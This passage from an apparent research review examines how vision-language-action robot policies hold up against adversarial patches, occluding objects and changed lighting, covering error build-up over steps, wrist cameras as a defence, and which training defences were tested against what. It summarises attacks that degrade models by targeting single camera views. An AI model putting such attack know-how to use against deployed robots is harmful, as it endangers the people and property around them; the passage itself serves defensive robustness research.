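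If each of 100 steps adds a one-millimetre error, the hand deviates by at most about one centimetre when the policy corrects itself and $L$ is 0.9. The limit rises to ten centimetres at $L=1$, and at $L=1.05$ it is 2.6 metres, which is too large to be useful. A certificate for single images therefore covers a whole task only if there is also a proof of how the policy and robot respond to errors, which is difficult to produce for a large neural network that handles objects. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), which proposes another training defence, also stresses that early action errors build up, and concludes that tests should measure completed tasks instead of the accuracy of single predictions.

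The size limit is also a problem because a printed square on the table may cover 5 percent of the third-person image but most of the wrist image just before the grasp. A mask large enough to cover the square in the wrist image would also hide the object. Even a perfect guarantee would show only that the patch does not change the action, which could be wrong even without the patch.

### The wrist camera as a defence

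Adding a second camera does not reduce normal performance and usually improves it a little. In the final version of LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues measured the largest benefit from a wrist camera when they moved the third-person camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4 percent of runs with the wrist camera and 10.4 percent without it. When they changed the lighting, which affects both views, the benefit was only 12 percentage points. A wrist camera seems to help most when the disturbance leaves its image intact, as in LIBERO-Occ.

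How much protection a second camera offers depends on whether the policy can work from either view alone. Suppose each camera's image is unusable in 10 percent of runs, independently of the other. A policy that can work from either image fails in 1 percent of runs, but one that needs both fails in 19 percent, almost twice as often as with a single camera.

Many current models are closer to the second case. The two-camera models in LIBERO-VPro usually failed without their wrist image, and DRIFT made π0 fail by attacking only that image. TAPDreamer did the same to FastWAM by attacking only the third-person view, probably because FastWAM's encoder processes both views as one picture and spreads the damage between them. Some policies in the black-frame experiment still completed about half of their tasks from the wrist view, but a black frame is a weaker test than a patch because it contains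 no pattern designed to mislead the model.

A second camera protects a model only if the two views fail independently, and they don't when both cameras see the patch. OAPA's square beneath an object greatly reduced the success of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, although both models had a wrist camera. An experimenter could find out which view does the harm by hiding the square from one simulated camera at a time. If success recovered only when the square was hidden from the wrist camera, adding that camera would have given the attacker a better target.

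### Protection against the other disturbances

Most training defences have been tested only against disturbances similar to those used in training. The table shows which of the three main disturbances each study reported testing.

| Defence | Adversarial patch | Object placed to hide the target | Changed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on LIBERO-Plus data | No | No | Yes |
| RobustVLA | No | No | Yes |
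| Training against sensor attacks | No | No | Lasers and projected images |
| Retrained encoder | Yes | No | No |

The evidence that defences work beyond the conditions they were trained for comes from smaller changes in those conditions. Xu and colleagues' encoder gave some protection against patches with a different objective. OpenVLA-OFT improved by 8.6 points on new starting poses after training that included no such poses, though the extra training itself may explain this. By contrast, BYOVLA gave π0 no measurable gain when the disturbance affected actions or instructions instead of images.

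A single defence probably won't work against patches, occlusion and unusual lighting alike. The retrained encoder learned to produce normal features when one square of the image is abnormal, but a red lamp changes the whole image. Training under many lamps teaches a policy to tolerate altered colours, but gives it no practice at finding a mug whose handle is hidden. Training only with occluders can even worsen performance in ordinary scenes, as it did in Luo and colleagues' tests. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations, as Lu and colleagues did when training against sensor attacks, should reduce that risk.

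### Robust, or blind to colour?

Xu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues report drops of one to three points on LIBERO, which is a poor test of whether a model has lost a visual cue. After training with random hues, SmolVLA did about as well on LIBERO without colour as with it, so a defence could destroy a model's colour recognition without lowering its LIBERO score.

This could plausibly happen with training on LIBERO-Plus data, which includes scenes under coloured lamps paired with the same movements as under the original lighting. Such scenes could teach a policy to ignore hue, although a lamp tints the whole scene and preserves more of the colour difference between two objects than random hues do. ChromaGuard avoided the loss of colour recognition in SmolVLA by leaving hue unchanged, but the LIBERO scores reported for the other training defences cannot rule out this loss.

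Ye and colleagues tested colour directly, on a real Franka arm that had to pick up an egg of a named colour. StarVLA-α succeeded in 77.1 percent of trials under familiar conditions and 68.0 percent with colours absent from its training. The robot must therefore have used colour, although this was a separately trained version of the model. Running the same task under a coloured lamp would show whether the model can recognise colours and cope with changed lighting at the same time.
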